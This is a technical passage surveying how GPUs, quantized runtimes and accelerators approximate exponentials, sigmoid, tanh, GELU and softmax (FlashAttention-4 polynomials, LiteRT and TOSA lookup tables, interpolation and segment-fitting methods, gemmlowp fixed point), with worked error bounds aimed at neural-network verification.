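NVIDIA describes intrinsics such as `__expf` as faster but less accurate. Most of the error in `__expf` arises before the special function unit runs. The unit computes powers of 2, so the code first multiplies the input by $\log_2 e\approx1.442695$. For $x=-15$ the exact product is −21.64042561, but 32-bit arithmetic with a 32-bit constant gives −21.64042473. This error of $8.8\times10^{-7}$ in the exponent makes the result about 6.6 ulps too large, even if the unit adds no error. The error tends to grow with the size of the input. The regular `expf` uses the same hardware instruction but stays near 2 ulps over its whole range, which requires a more careful range reduction.

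The flag is part of the deployment environment, so a verifier can't find it in the model file. A kernel compiled without the flag may still use the less accurate functions, because programmers can call the intrinsics directly. NVIDIA's *Single Precision Intrinsics* now lists an intrinsic for tanh, which did not exist when Juffa tested the hardware instruction. Attention kernels often skip the intrinsics and issue the hardware instruction for $2^x$ themselves.

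### Softmax in FlashAttention-4

FlashAttention is a family of kernels that compute attention in blocks, so that the GPU never has to store the full matrix of scores. This complicates the subtraction of the largest score in softmax, because a kernel that has seen only the first few blocks doesn't yet know the row's maximum. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running maximum $m_j$, a running sum of exponentials $\ell_j$ and a running output $O_j$. After block $j$, with scores $S_j$ and value vectors $V_j$, it updates them as follows:

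$$m_j=\max(m_{j-1},\max S_j)$$

$$\ell_j=e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,\ell_{j-1}+\sum e^{S_j-m_j}$$

$$O_j=e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}\,O_{j-1}+e^{S_j-m_j}V_j$$

The factor $e^{m_{j-1}-m_j}$ rescales the earlier results to the new maximum. At the end, the kernel divides the output by the sum. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same result as a softmax over the whole row.

FlashAttention-4 is the version for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. Each of the B200's 148 multiprocessors has tensor cores, which multiply matrices at 8,192 operations per clock cycle, and a special function unit, which computes 16 exponentials per cycle. A typical block of 128 rows and 128 columns needs 16,384 exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles. The two matrix multiplications for that block also take 1,024 cycles. On Hopper, the previous generation, the exponentials took the same number of cycles but the multiplications took twice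 as many, so the exponentials have become a bottleneck on Blackwell. Zadouri and colleagues note that the newer B300 doubles the rate to 32 exponentials per cycle.

The kernel relieves the special function unit by computing some exponentials on the ordinary multiply-add units, which can work at the same time. It uses range reduction and Horner's rule, like a math library, but with base 2 and a cubic polynomial. The blog post that accompanies the paper, *FlashAttention-4*, gives its rounded coefficients:

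$$2^f\approx1+0.6951f+0.2276f^2+0.0771f^3,\qquad 0\le f<1$$

The kernel splits the input $x$ into a whole number and a fraction $f$ by adding $2^{23}+2^{22}$ and rounding down. 32-bit floats of that size are 1 apart, so the sum has no fractional part, and subtracting the same constant leaves the whole number. For $x=-2.7$, the whole number is −3 and $f=0.3$. The polynomial gives 1.231096 for $2^{0.3}$, and the kernel then adds −3 to the exponent bits to get 0.153887. The exact value of $2^{-2.7}$ is 0.153893.

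Zadouri and colleagues measured the polynomial's accuracy before and after rounding to bfloat16, the format in which the kernel passes the exponentials to the next matrix multiplication:

| Method | Largest relative error in 32 bits | Average in 32 bits | Largest after rounding to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware unit | $1.41\times10^{-7}$ | $3.04\times10^{-8}$ | $3.89\times10^{-3}$ |
| Degree 3 | $8.77\times10^{-5}$ | $5.43\times10^{-5}$ | $3.90\times10^{-3}$ |
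| Degree 4 | $3.05\times10^{-6}$ | $1.84\times10^{-6}$ | $3.89\times10^{-3}$ |
| Degree 5 | $1.44\times10^{-7}$ | $5.48\times10^{-8}$ | $3.89\times10^{-3}$ |

Before rounding to bfloat16, the cubic's largest error is about 600 times the hardware's. After rounding, their largest errors are almost the same, because the rounding error is much larger than the error of either method. At $x=-2.7$, for example, both results round to 0.154297.

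These measurements use a random sample of less than half a per cent of the 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, so they are not proven bounds either. But the polynomial, though less accurate than the hardware unit in this kernel, is easier to analyze. Its coefficients are in public code and each multiply-add follows IEEE 754, so a developer can derive a rigorous error bound as for a math library.

The kernel also saves work by rescaling earlier results only when the running maximum has grown by more than a threshold, typically 8 in base-2 scores (a factor of 256). Otherwise it keeps using the old maximum. Suppose the first block contains a single score of 10 and the second a single score of 13, both already converted to base 2. The usual method scales the first contribution down to 1/8 and adds 1 for the second. FlashAttention-4 keeps 10 as its reference, so the contributions are 1 and 8. Both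 methods give weights of 1/9 and 8/9.

This shortcut never changes the result in exact arithmetic, but it can in floating-point arithmetic. If the second score is 12.7, its contribution is $2^{2.7}\approx6.498$, which rounds to 6.5 in bfloat16. With the usual rescaling, the contribution is exactly 1 and needs no rounding. The executed function therefore depends on the threshold and on the order in which the kernel processes the scores, neither of which is part of the definition of softmax.

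### Two exponentials in one row

FlashAttention-4 uses the polynomial for only 10 to 25 per cent of the entries in each softmax row and the hardware unit for the rest, so a single row can contain values from two different approximations of the exponential. The polynomial needs extra registers, the multiprocessor's fastest and scarcest storage, and using it for every entry could force the kernel to move data to slower memory.

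According to the blog post, a tunable parameter sets which portion of a 128-element row uses the hardware and which uses the polynomial. The size of a score doesn't affect which one it gets. Zadouri and colleagues chose the fraction by experiment for each block size, based on the relative speeds of matrix multiplication and exponentials. A GPU with a faster exponential unit, such as the B300, could therefore need a different split. The same model with the same inputs would then apply a different function to some scores on that GPU than on others.

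The cubic and the hardware usually agree after rounding. Zadouri and colleagues report that they match to within one bfloat16 ulp on 99 per cent of inputs, but this figure probably refers to identical results. The cubic's error is at most about 2 per cent of the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, so the rounded results should never differ by more than one ulp. They differ when a rounding boundary lies between the two unrounded values, and the average error suggests that this should happen for about one input in a hundred.

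For example, at $x=-0.49613$ the exact value of $2^x$ is 0.709006, just above the midpoint between two bfloat16 numbers, and the hardware result rounds up to 0.710938. The polynomial gives about 0.708944, just below the midpoint, and rounds down to 0.707031. If two positions in the same row have this score but the kernel sends them to different units, their weights differ by about half a per cent. Exact softmax gives equal scores equal weights, and reordering the scores only reorders the weights. A proof may rely on either property, but neither holds exactly for this kernel.

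This difference is small compared with many other errors in a 16-bit computation, and a verifier can cover both functions with one error bound wide enough for the less accurate one. A bound based only on the hardware unit's accuracy would be too narrow for the polynomial's unrounded output. Users may also get such a kernel without choosing it, since the blog post reports that newer versions of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, include many of the same optimizations.

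### Chebyshev polynomials on a systolic array

*StreamAttention* (Førland and Kung, 2026) removes the separate exponential unit and computes every exponential on the circuits that also multiply the matrices. These circuits form a systolic array, a grid of multiply-add cells that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock cycle. Each cell in a 128-by-128 grid holds one attention score and evaluates a cubic polynomial for it in three cycles. The cells work in parallel with a slight offset, so the exponentials add only three cycles to the time per block.

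The polynomial is a Chebyshev approximation, which spreads the error over the interval and comes close to the minimax polynomial. Its largest relative error is about $6.9\times10^{-4}$, nearly eight times that of the FlashAttention-4 cubic before rounding, though both have degree 3. The error is larger mainly because the cells cut the intermediate result to 16 bits before each multiplication. Førland and Kung find that a higher degree brings little or no improvement for this reason.

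The design also treats the running maximum differently. If a score is a new maximum, the array scales down the accumulated output. Otherwise, it scales down the new contribution. This requires only one exponential per score. However, at every new maximum the array multiplies all earlier contributions by another approximate exponential, so the weight of an early score can accumulate several approximation errors.

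Førland and Kung tested three trained models with the attention computation replaced by a bit-exact software emulator of their hardware. On the language model Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, changed from 11.2549 to 11.2548. The question-answering score of BERT-Large rose by 0.017 points. A Vision Transformer classified one fewer of 50,000 images correctly. Its accuracy fell by the same amount with a degree-4 polynomial and with a piecewise-linear approximation, so the 16-bit arithmetic is a more likely cause than the cubic. The drop disproves any claim that the emulated network always predicts the same class as the 32-bit one, though it is negligible for most users.

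The hardware takes up 34 per cent more area than a plain array and uses about 6 per cent more power for ordinary matrix multiplication. But Førland and Kung estimate that it cuts the energy for attention by a factor of up to 2.8, mostly because the scores no longer travel to memory and back. These estimates come from simulation and circuit synthesis with an old 130-nanometre process and a clock of only 10 MHz. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and Førland and Kung expect a competitive clock speed to require further changes to the cells.

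Førland and Kung release both the circuit description and the bit-exact emulator, which helps verification because the executed exponential has an exact public definition. They checked the emulator against a simulation of the circuit only for small arrays. SystolicAttention, the closest earlier design, uses a piecewise-linear exponential. This helps verifiers further because, apart from rounding, the function on that hardware already has the form that they would otherwise introduce as a surrogate.

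## Lookup tables in quantized inference and accelerators

Quantized networks can avoid computing exponentials at run time. An 8-bit input has only 256 possible codes, so a compiler can compute the activation for each code in advance and store the results in a lookup table. The device then uses the input's code to look up the result. A full table for 16-bit inputs would need too much memory on many small devices, so their hardware stores fewer points and interpolates linearly between them.

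### A sigmoid with 256 entries

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's software for running models on phones and other small devices. Its 8-bit codes run from −128 to 127. For the sigmoid, which LiteRT calls LOGISTIC, the *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* fixes the output scale at 1/256 and the output zero point at −128. The representable outputs are therefore the multiples of 1/256 from 0 to 255/256. The specification doesn't fix the input scale, which depends on the model.

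Suppose the input has a scale of 1/16 and a zero point of 0, so that its codes cover the range from −8 to 7.9375. The compiler for the Ethos-U, a family of small neural-network processors from Arm, builds 8-bit tables one entry at a time. For input code 16, its method works as follows:

1. Turn the code into a real number: $16\times\tfrac1{16}=1$.
2. Evaluate the smooth function there: $\sigma(1)\approx0.731059$.
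3. Divide by the output scale, round, and add the zero point: 187.15 becomes 187, and $187-128=59$.
4. Clamp the result to the range from −128 to 127, which changes nothing in this case.

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum, its pre-activation, is 1.03. Dividing by the input scale gives 16.48, which rounds to code 16. The table returns code 59, which stands for 187/256, or about 0.7305. The smooth sigmoid gives $\sigma(1.03)\approx0.7369$, so the error is 0.0064. Most of the error comes from rounding the input to 1, because the table has no entry between 1 and 1.0625.

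The same two roundings give a bound for every input in the range. Rounding the input moves it by at most half a step, or 1/32. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so this changes the output by at most $\tfrac1{32}\times\tfrac14\approx0.0078$. Rounding the output adds at most half of 1/256, or about 0.0020:

$$|\text{table}-\sigma(x)|\;\le\;\tfrac1{128}+\tfrac1{512}\;\approx\;0.0098$$

The bound is nearly tight. The largest error across the table's entries is about 0.0092, which occurs for inputs just above 0.40625. These inputs round to 0.4375, where the table returns 156/256.

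At the upper end of the range the clamp takes over, as these entries show:

| Input code | Input value | $256\,\sigma(x)$ | Table returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −128 | −8 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 128 | 128/256 |
| 16 | 1 | 187.15 | 187/256 |
| 83 | 5.1875 | 254.58 | 255/256 |
| 127 | 7.9375 | 255.91 | 255/256 |

The last entry would round to 256, but an output of 1 has no code, so the table saturates at 255/256, which it returns for all 45 input codes from 83 upwards. Clamping can make the output too low by up to 1/256, twice the usual maximum rounding error, but the sigmoid is so flat there that the total error stays well below 0.0098.

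A sigmoid in 32-bit floating point can return exactly 1. This table never does, but it returns exactly 0 for every input code that represents −6.25 or less. A proof that the smooth sigmoid stays below 1 therefore holds for the table, but a proof that it stays above 0 doesn't. The symmetry $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=1$ also fails, since the outputs at 7 and −7 add up to 255/256.

A smaller input step reduces rounding error but narrows the range the table covers. A step of 1/32 halves the input-rounding error, but the range ends at about 3.97. The table returns 251/256 for every larger input, which can be too low by almost 0.02. A step of 1/8 covers −16 to 15.875 but doubles the input-rounding error, to 0.0156.

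For tanh, Google fixes the output scale at 1/128 and the zero point at 0. The outputs then run from −1 to 127/128, so the table cannot return 1. The maximum slope of tanh is 1, four times the sigmoid's, and its output steps are twice as large. With an input step of 1/16, the error bound is $\tfrac1{32}+\tfrac1{256}\approx0.035$.

The specification has no entry for GELU, so the model's own output scale applies. At a scale of 0.02, the erf and tanh formulas differ by at most 0.024 of an output step, so tables built from them would probably agree in all but a few entries. The sigmoid formula can differ by a whole step, so its table would differ in many entries. In each case, the device returns the values in its table, whatever formula the model file specifies.

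Softmax doesn't fit into such a table because each output depends on all the scores. A runtime can look up the exponentials, but it still has to add them and divide. The output format also affects the result, since Google gives softmax the same scale and zero point as the sigmoid. A classifier with 1,000 equally likely classes should return 0.001 for each, but that is only 0.256 of an output step, so with rounding to nearest every class gets a probability of 0.

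### What LiteRT and TOSA guarantee

A lookup table removes one cause of disagreement between devices. If a compiler evaluates the sigmoid in double precision with an error of one ulp, the value before rounding shifts by at most about $3\times10^{-14}$ of an output step. This shift can change a table entry only if the exact value lies that close to a midpoint between two output levels. The choice of math library therefore matters far less for a table than for floating-point inference.

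A kernel may also round ties differently or use a fixed-point polynomial instead of a table. Google accepts that hardware restrictions can cause small departures from the specification and lead to "implementations that are not bit-exact". It promises a suite of tests with per-operation tolerances based on several models, but states that hard guarantees are impossible. A proof that uses the 256 values from one compiler covers devices that use this table, but it may not cover every device that runs LiteRT models.

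The Tensor Operator Set Architecture (TOSA) defines a small set of basic operations into which compilers can translate models for many kinds of processors. ML Platform's *TOSA 1.0.2 specification* sets a stricter rule, requiring the result of every integer operation to match its reference pseudocode exactly. TOSA's TABLE operation looks up an 8-bit input in a table of 256 entries. TOSA had previously used a longer sequence of rescaling and interpolation. Arm (2021) added the direct lookup to an early version because the simple 8-bit case was hard to recognize in that sequence.

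TOSA takes the table's contents as an input to the operation, like the weights, and doesn't prescribe them. Arm's *Activation Functions*, the chapter on activations in an older version of the specification, leaves the choice of an appropriate table to each implementation. Version 1.0.2 also lets the compiler choose scales and ranges for elementwise integer operations. Two compilers can therefore turn the same model into different tables and both comply. Compliant devices that run the same compiled graph must return the same integers if the specification defines the result as predictable.

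TOSA's integer profile requires the table to be a constant known at compile time, so a verifier working on the compiled graph can read every entry. An optional extension lets a program supply the table at run time instead. Another extension, still experimental, allows inexact rounding in RESCALE, the operation that scales results between number formats. ML Platform warns that its conformance tests are not exhaustive, so a device may pass them and still deviate from the specification.

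The exactness rule doesn't apply to floating point. For a 32-bit exponential, TOSA allows an error of roughly $3+2|x|$ ulps, or 33 ulps at $x=-15$. Version 1.0 increased the allowed error for several functions, including exp and tanh, according to Arm's release notes.

Arm finalized version 1.0.0 of the TOSA specification in May 2025 (Arm, 2025), and 1.0.2 is a later patch. ML Platform's *TOSA Roadmap* lists version 1.1 as a concept for May 2026 and describes it as backward compatible. The specification rules out changes to what an operator's pseudocode computes within a major version, so table lookups should work the same way throughout 1.x.

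### Interpolation for 16-bit inputs

The size of a direct table doubles with every additional input bit. *PALUTE* (2026), which describes an accelerator that computes inside memory chips, uses inputs with 16 possible values, from −8 to 7, so it needs only 16 entries. A table for 8-bit inputs needs 256 entries, and one for 16-bit inputs needs 65,536, which take up 128 kilobytes at two bytes each. *PALUTE* also notes the drawback that changing the function, range or precision usually means generating a new table.

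TOSA's 16-bit TABLE operation needs only 513 entries, or about one kilobyte. The upper 9 bits of the input select one of 512 segments, and the lower 7 bits give the position within it. If $T_i$ and $T_{i+1}$ are the table entries at the ends of the segment and $f$ is the position, a whole number from 0 to 127, the operation returns

$$128\,T_i+(T_{i+1}-T_i)\,f$$

This is 128 times the value linearly interpolated between the two entries. The compiler can then add a RESCALE operation, which divides the result by 128 and rounds it to 16 bits.

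Arm gives an example table for the sigmoid. It covers inputs from −16 to 16 in steps of 1/16, and each entry is $32768\,\sigma(x)$, rounded to a whole number. One step in the input code is then 1/2048. A pre-activation of 1.03 becomes code 2109, which falls into the segment from 1 to 1.0625 at position 61. The entries at the two ends are 23,955 and 24,352, so the operation returns

$$128\times23955+397\times61=3090457$$

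Dividing by 128 and rounding gives 24,144, which represents 0.73682. The smooth value is 0.73692, so the error is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0064 for the 8-bit table.

To bound the interpolation error, take a segment from $a$ to $b$ and let $P$ be the straight line that meets $f$ at both ends. Let $e=f-P$, choose a point $x$ inside the segment, and define

$$g(t)=e(t)-e(x)\,\frac{(t-a)(t-b)}{(x-a)(x-b)}$$

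This function is zero at $a$, $x$ and $b$. Between two zeros of a smooth function its derivative must be zero somewhere, so $g'$ has at least two zeros and $g''$ at least one, at some point $\xi$. Since $P$ is a straight line, $e''=f''$. Setting $g''(\xi)=0$ and solving for $e(x)$ gives

$$e(x)=\tfrac12 f''(\xi)\,(x-a)(x-b)$$

Between $a$ and $b$, $|(x-a)(x-b)|$ is largest at the midpoint, where it equals $h^2/4$ with $h=b-a$. The error is therefore at most $\tfrac{h^2}{8}\max|f''|$, the same bound as for a piecewise-linear surrogate. For the sigmoid, $\max|f''|$ is about 0.096, so with $h=1/16$ the error is at most about $4.7\times10^{-5}$.

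Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *NLI*, give the same bound and add a separate term for finite precision, which depends on the formats of the stored values and of the arithmetic. For the 16-bit sigmoid table, three rounding errors come on top of the interpolation error:

| Source of error | Largest effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Rounding the input to a multiple of 1/2048 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ |
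| Interpolation | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| Rounding the table entries | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Rounding the output | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |

The total is about $1.4\times10^{-4}$, one seventieth of the bound for the 8-bit table. The actual maximum is lower because the first two errors peak at different inputs. The slope is greatest at 0, where the second derivative is zero. More segments would reduce the error only up to a point, since input rounding alone can cause an error of $6.1\times10^{-5}$.

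Arm's example table for tanh covers −8 to 8 in steps of 1/32. Because $\tanh(x)=2\sigma(2x)-1$, its segments correspond exactly to those of the sigmoid table, and its interpolation error is twice as large, at $9.4\times10^{-5}$.

The interpolation error also has the same sign across each side of zero. For positive inputs the sigmoid curves downwards, so a line between two points on it runs below the curve and every interpolated value is slightly too low before rounding. For negative inputs it is slightly too high. Errors with the same sign can add up in the next layer. The Arm compiler for the Ethos-U counters this by measuring the error at the midpoint of each segment and shifting the stored value by half of it. For positive inputs, the line then runs a little above the curve near the ends of the segment and a little below it in the middle, and the largest interpolation error falls by about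 half. The correction is a whole number of output steps. For a sigmoid on this grid it is about one step of 1/32768, since the midpoint error is at most about 1.5 steps.

The compiler then packs each segment into one 32-bit entry, with the starting value in one half and the difference to the next value in the other, so the hardware needs no second lookup. Because of the midpoint correction, the entries can differ from those in Arm's own example table, although both tables come from the same smooth sigmoid.

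Some libraries ship with fixed tables. An old version of CMSIS-NN, Arm's neural-network library for microcontrollers, has 256-entry tables for sigmoid and tanh that cover inputs from −8 to 8. Its documentation cites $\sigma(8)\approx0.99966$ and $\tanh(8)\approx0.9999998$ to justify the cut-off. For 16-bit values, the library also has a pair of tables, with steps of 1/32 for inputs between −2 and 2, where the curves bend most, and steps of 1/16 elsewhere.

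### Segments from a small ReLU network

An interpolation table with 513 entries is small for a processor but large for a circuit that a chip needs many copies of, so designers of such circuits often use 8 or 16 segments of unequal width instead. The circuit stores a slope $k$ and an intercept $t$ for each segment. It compares the input with the stored breakpoints to find the segment, then computes $kx+t$.

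The segments need unequal widths because the error depends on the curvature. GELU's second derivative is about 0.8 at zero and close to 0 for inputs far from zero. With eight equal segments between −4 and 4, the error bound near zero would be about 0.1, while the outer segments would be far more accurate than necessary.

NN-LUT, a method from 2022, finds the segments by training a neural network with one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

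$$N(x)=c+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jx+b_j)$$

Each hidden neuron switches on or off at $x=-b_j/w_j$, and between these points the network is linear. With $n$ hidden neurons there are at most $n$ breakpoints and $n+1$ segments. To build the table, a program sorts the breakpoints and finds which neurons are on in each segment. The segment's slope is the sum of $v_jw_j$ over those neurons, and its intercept is $c$ plus the sum of their $v_jb_j$. Before rounding, the table computes exactly the same function as the small network.

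A network with two hidden neurons shows the conversion:

$$N(x)=\tfrac14\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-\tfrac14\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

Below −2, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between −2 and 2, only the first is on, and the output is $x/4 + 1/2$. Above 2, both are on, their slopes cancel, and the output is 1. This is a crude approximation of the sigmoid with three segments. It returns 0.75 at $x=1$, where the true value is 0.731, and its largest error is 0.119, at $x=\pm2$.

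Training minimizes the error on sample inputs, so it doesn't control the error outside their range. Yu and colleagues tested this with SiLU, the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, in seven of the many language models that use it. Its inputs frequently exceeded 100 in absolute value, but NN-LUT was designed and validated for inputs between −5 and 5. Beyond the last breakpoint, the error keeps growing. If the last segment has a slope of 1.01 instead of 1, its error rises by almost 1 between $x=5$ and $x=100$. With NN-LUT tables in place of the original functions, the models' perplexity on a standard text collection rose to as much as 70,000, which means they could no longer predict text. Training on the range from −150 to 150 didn't solve the problem, because the optimization became unstable and the fit was poor where the curve bends.

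These results come from a group that proposes its own replacement and that used a reimplementation, since the original code is not public. They are probably weak evidence about the smaller models NN-LUT was designed for. But they show that an error bound for an approximated activation has limited use without the input range where it holds, and that a verifier has to check that the network's pre-activations stay within this range.

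The replacement, NLI, uses 259 table points and covers all finite numbers in the 16-bit floating-point format. It starts from the fact that the best way to place cutpoints up to some position depends only on where the previous cutpoint lies and on the best placement up to there. If $D_L(k)$ is the smallest error when the cutpoint number $L$ lies at the floating-point number $x_k$, then

$$D_L(k)=\min_{i<k}\big[D_{L-1}(i)+\mathrm{Err}(i\to k)\big]$$

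where $\mathrm{Err}(i\to k)$ is the average relative error of a straight line from $x_i$ to $x_k$. (The full method adds a penalty for inputs beyond the last cutpoint.) A program can fill in these values one after the other and then trace back the best choice. It needs no training data, and one table serves every layer and every model.

Yu and colleagues use this search for only 11 cutpoints, which takes less than ten minutes on a GPU, compared with about five hours for all 259. They then divide each of the eight inner intervals into 32 equal parts and leave the two outer ones whole, so the layout is optimal for the 11 points but not necessarily for the whole table. For the exponential and the reciprocal square root, they report a maximum absolute error below $1.2\times10^{-3}$, and the language models they tested performed almost as well as with 32-bit functions. The search minimizes the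 average error, but a proof needs the maximum. Anyone who has the table can find it by checking every finite input, since this format has at most 63,488.

### Breakpoints that survive quantization

NN-LUT and NLI work with relatively precise numbers, but in a network with 8-bit activations the input is already a small integer $q$ that stands for $Sq$, where $S$ is the scale. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Quantization-Aware Approximation for Non-Linear Operations in Transformers*, apply the line segments directly to $q$. Their method, GQA-LUT, uses the identity

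$$k\,(Sq)+b=S\left(kq+\frac bS\right)$$

The slope is the same for every scale. If $S$ is a power of two, the circuit computes $b/S$ by shifting bits instead of dividing. Each breakpoint $p$ must also be converted to an integer, so it becomes $p/S$ rounded to the nearest code.

This rounding can assign an input to the wrong segment. For example, with a breakpoint at −0.65 and a scale of 1/4, dividing gives −2.6, which rounds to −3. Code −3 stands for −0.75 and belongs to the left segment, but the circuit uses the right segment's line, 0.1 beyond the point where the two lines meet. If their slopes differ by 0.2, the error is 0.02. With a scale of 1/64, the same breakpoint rounds to −42, which stands for −0.65625, and the error is 0.00125. In general, the error is at most half the scale times the difference in slope. Dong and colleagues call this breakpoint deviation and find that large scales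 cause more than 90 per cent of the total error if the search ignores it.

GQA-LUT therefore includes the rounding in its search for breakpoints. For an eight-segment table, it starts with 50 random sets of seven breakpoints. In each of 500 rounds, it swaps parts between sets, randomly rounds breakpoints in some sets to a multiple of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/64, and favours the sets whose segments have the lowest mean squared error against the smooth function on a grid of points. As a result, the sets that remain at the end tend to fit well even after rounding. A final step rounds slopes and intercepts to multiples of 1/32 by default.

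Dong and colleagues compared this with their own reimplementation of NN-LUT, whose parameters they rounded to the same 8-bit precision. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over different scales where the function has a scaled input:

| Function | Segments | NN-LUT | GQA-LUT without rounding in the search | GQA-LUT with rounding in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 8 | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | $9.4\times10^{-5}$ |
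| GELU | 16 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | $9.9\times10^{-5}$ | $9.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Exponential | 8 | $6.4\times10^{-4}$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Exponential | 16 | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Division | 8 | $2.7\times10^{-3}$ | $7.8\times10^{-4}$ | $8.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Division | 16 | $2.4\times10^{-3}$ | $1.3\times10^{-3}$ | $1.4\times10^{-3}$ |

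The square root of such a figure gives a typical error, which for GELU with eight segments is about 0.036 with NN-LUT and 0.010 with GQA-LUT. Doubling the segments to 16 does not improve GELU under the full method and makes division worse. In exact arithmetic, a well-chosen set of 16 segments is always at least as good as one of 8, so the rounding of the parameters probably limits the accuracy here.

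The effect on whole networks was small. Dong and colleagues replaced all the nonlinear functions in two vision models that label every pixel of a street scene. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over all classes. The baseline is the same model with 8-bit weights and activations but without the eight-segment tables:

| Model | Baseline | NN-LUT | GQA-LUT with rounding in the search |
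|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer-B0 | 74.60% | 73.46% | 74.53% |
| EfficientViT-B0 | 74.17% | 73.27% | 74.15% |

The reported figures come from models fine-tuned with the approximations in place, so the weights could adapt to the line segments. A verifier that combines these weights with the smooth GELU analyses a network that was used in neither training nor deployment.

Designers accept such coarse functions because they save chip area and power. In a simulated 28-nanometre process, an 8-bit unit with eight segments takes up 961 square micrometres and uses 0.40 milliwatts, while a 32-bit floating-point unit with eight segments takes up 5,135 square micrometres and uses 2.02 milliwatts. Using 16 segments instead of eight increases the area of the 8-bit unit by about 70 per cent.

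### Steps and line segments in place of curves

A network that runs on such hardware contains no smooth activation. As a function of the real-valued pre-activation, the 8-bit table is a step function. In the example with an input step of 1/16, it returns 187/256 for every input between 0.96875 and 1.03125, then jumps to 190/256. The interpolating units follow line segments, 512 in TOSA's 16-bit operation and 8 or 16 in GQA-LUT, and rounding breaks each segment into small steps. Moving GQA-LUT's breakpoints to whole codes can also leave a jump between neighbouring segments.

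A verifier that handles piecewise-linear functions can encode a lookup-table activation exactly, apart from the rounding. The number of pieces can still be a problem, since a ReLU has two and a TOSA sigmoid has 512. However, if the entries of a sigmoid or tanh table never decrease, the output never decreases as the input grows, because both direct lookup and interpolation use exact integer arithmetic. A verifier can then find the smallest and largest outputs over a range of inputs with two lookups, one at each end of the range. Some verifiers also build their own tables to save time, even where the device doesn't use one.

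The jumps matter for proofs that rely on the slope. The smooth sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a change of 0.001 in its input changes the output by at most 0.00025. In the 8-bit table, the same change can move the input from one step to the next and raise the output by 4/256, or about 0.016, more than sixty times as much.

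## Integer and low-degree polynomials for GELU and softmax

Processors without floating-point units can also compute an activation with integer additions, multiplications and shifts instead of a lookup table. Polynomials suit encrypted inference too, in which a server runs a network on data it can't read, because additions and multiplications are the fastest operations in most of its protocols. These polynomials are usually shorter and less accurate than those in math libraries, and some developers retrain the network to compensate.

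### Exponential, sigmoid and tanh in gemmlowp

gemmlowp is Google's library for multiplying matrices of small integers. It also contains fixed-point activation functions, which TensorFlow Lite has used. The code in Debian's *fixedpoint.h* stores each number as a signed integer of 32 or 16 bits and fixes how many bits stand before the binary point. With 32 bits and none before the point, the integer $n$ represents $n/2^{31}$, so the values run from −1 to just below 1. The number 1 has no representation, and the code uses the largest available value, $1-2^{-31}$, in its place.

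To multiply two such numbers, the code forms the full 64-bit product of the integers, divides it by $2^{31}$ and rounds to the nearest integer. For 0.5 and 0.25, the integers are $2^{30}$ and $2^{29}$, and the result is $2^{28}$, which represents 0.125. The only exception is −1 times −1, where the code returns the largest representable value because 1 is out of range.

For inputs $a$ from −1/4 up to 0, the exponential is a fourth-degree Taylor polynomial around the middle of the interval. With $t=a+\tfrac18$,

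$$e^a\approx e^{-1/8}\left(1+t+\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{t^3}{6}+\frac{t^4}{24}\right)$$

Since $|t|$ is at most 1/8, the missing terms change the result by at most about $2.3\times10^{-7}$, or 490 steps of the 32-bit format. A minimax polynomial of the same degree would reduce the maximum error to about a sixteenth of that.

For inputs below −1/4, the code splits off a multiple of 1/4 and corrects the result with stored constants. For example, it splits −2.9 into −0.15 and −2.75, where 2.75 is $2+\tfrac12+\tfrac14$. It then evaluates the polynomial at −0.15 and multiplies by the stored values of $e^{-2}$, $e^{-1/2}$ and $e^{-1/4}$. Seven constants, from $e^{-1/4}$ to $e^{-16}$, are enough for every input down to −32, and the code returns 0 for anything lower.

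The sigmoid also needs a division. For a positive $x$, the code sets $d=(1+e^{-x})/2$, which lies between 1/2 and 1, and approximates $1/d$ by Newton–Raphson iteration:

$$y_0=\frac{48}{17}-\frac{32}{17}d,\qquad y_{n+1}=y_n+y_n(1-d\,y_n)$$

The starting value has a relative error of at most 1/17, and each round squares the error. After three rounds it is at most $1.4\times10^{-10}$, apart from rounding. For $x=1$, the successive values are 1.53611, 1.45837, 1.46211 and 1.46212. Half of the last value approximates the sigmoid as 0.73105852. The exact value is 0.73105858, so the error is about one ulp of a 32-bit floating-point number.

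For negative inputs, the code subtracts the sigmoid of $|x|$ from $1-2^{-31}$, which it uses in place of 1. The sum $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$ is therefore $1-2^{-31}$, except at $x=0$, where the code returns exactly 1/2 and the sum is 1. The code computes tanh by the same method, with the formula $(1-e^{-2x})/(1+e^{-2x})$.

The source file contains no error bound, but every step is an integer operation with known rounding, so a developer can derive one or test every input. The results should also be the same on every processor, though the code relies on compilers to shift negative numbers in the usual way, which a comment describes as "implementation-defined, but in-practice-consistent".

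### I-BERT's second-degree GELU

A 32-bit gemmlowp sigmoid can take 19 multiplications. Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *I-BERT*, showed that transformers can manage with far less. They replaced erf with a polynomial of degree two:

$$L(u)=\operatorname{sgn}(u)\left[-0.2888\,\big(\min(|u|,1.769)-1.769\big)^2+1\right]$$

$$\text{i-GELU}(x)=\frac x2\left(1+L\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)$$

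Because of the sign function, the polynomial only has to fit the positive side. The parabola peaks at 1 when $u=1.769$, and the min operation keeps $L$ at 1 for larger inputs.

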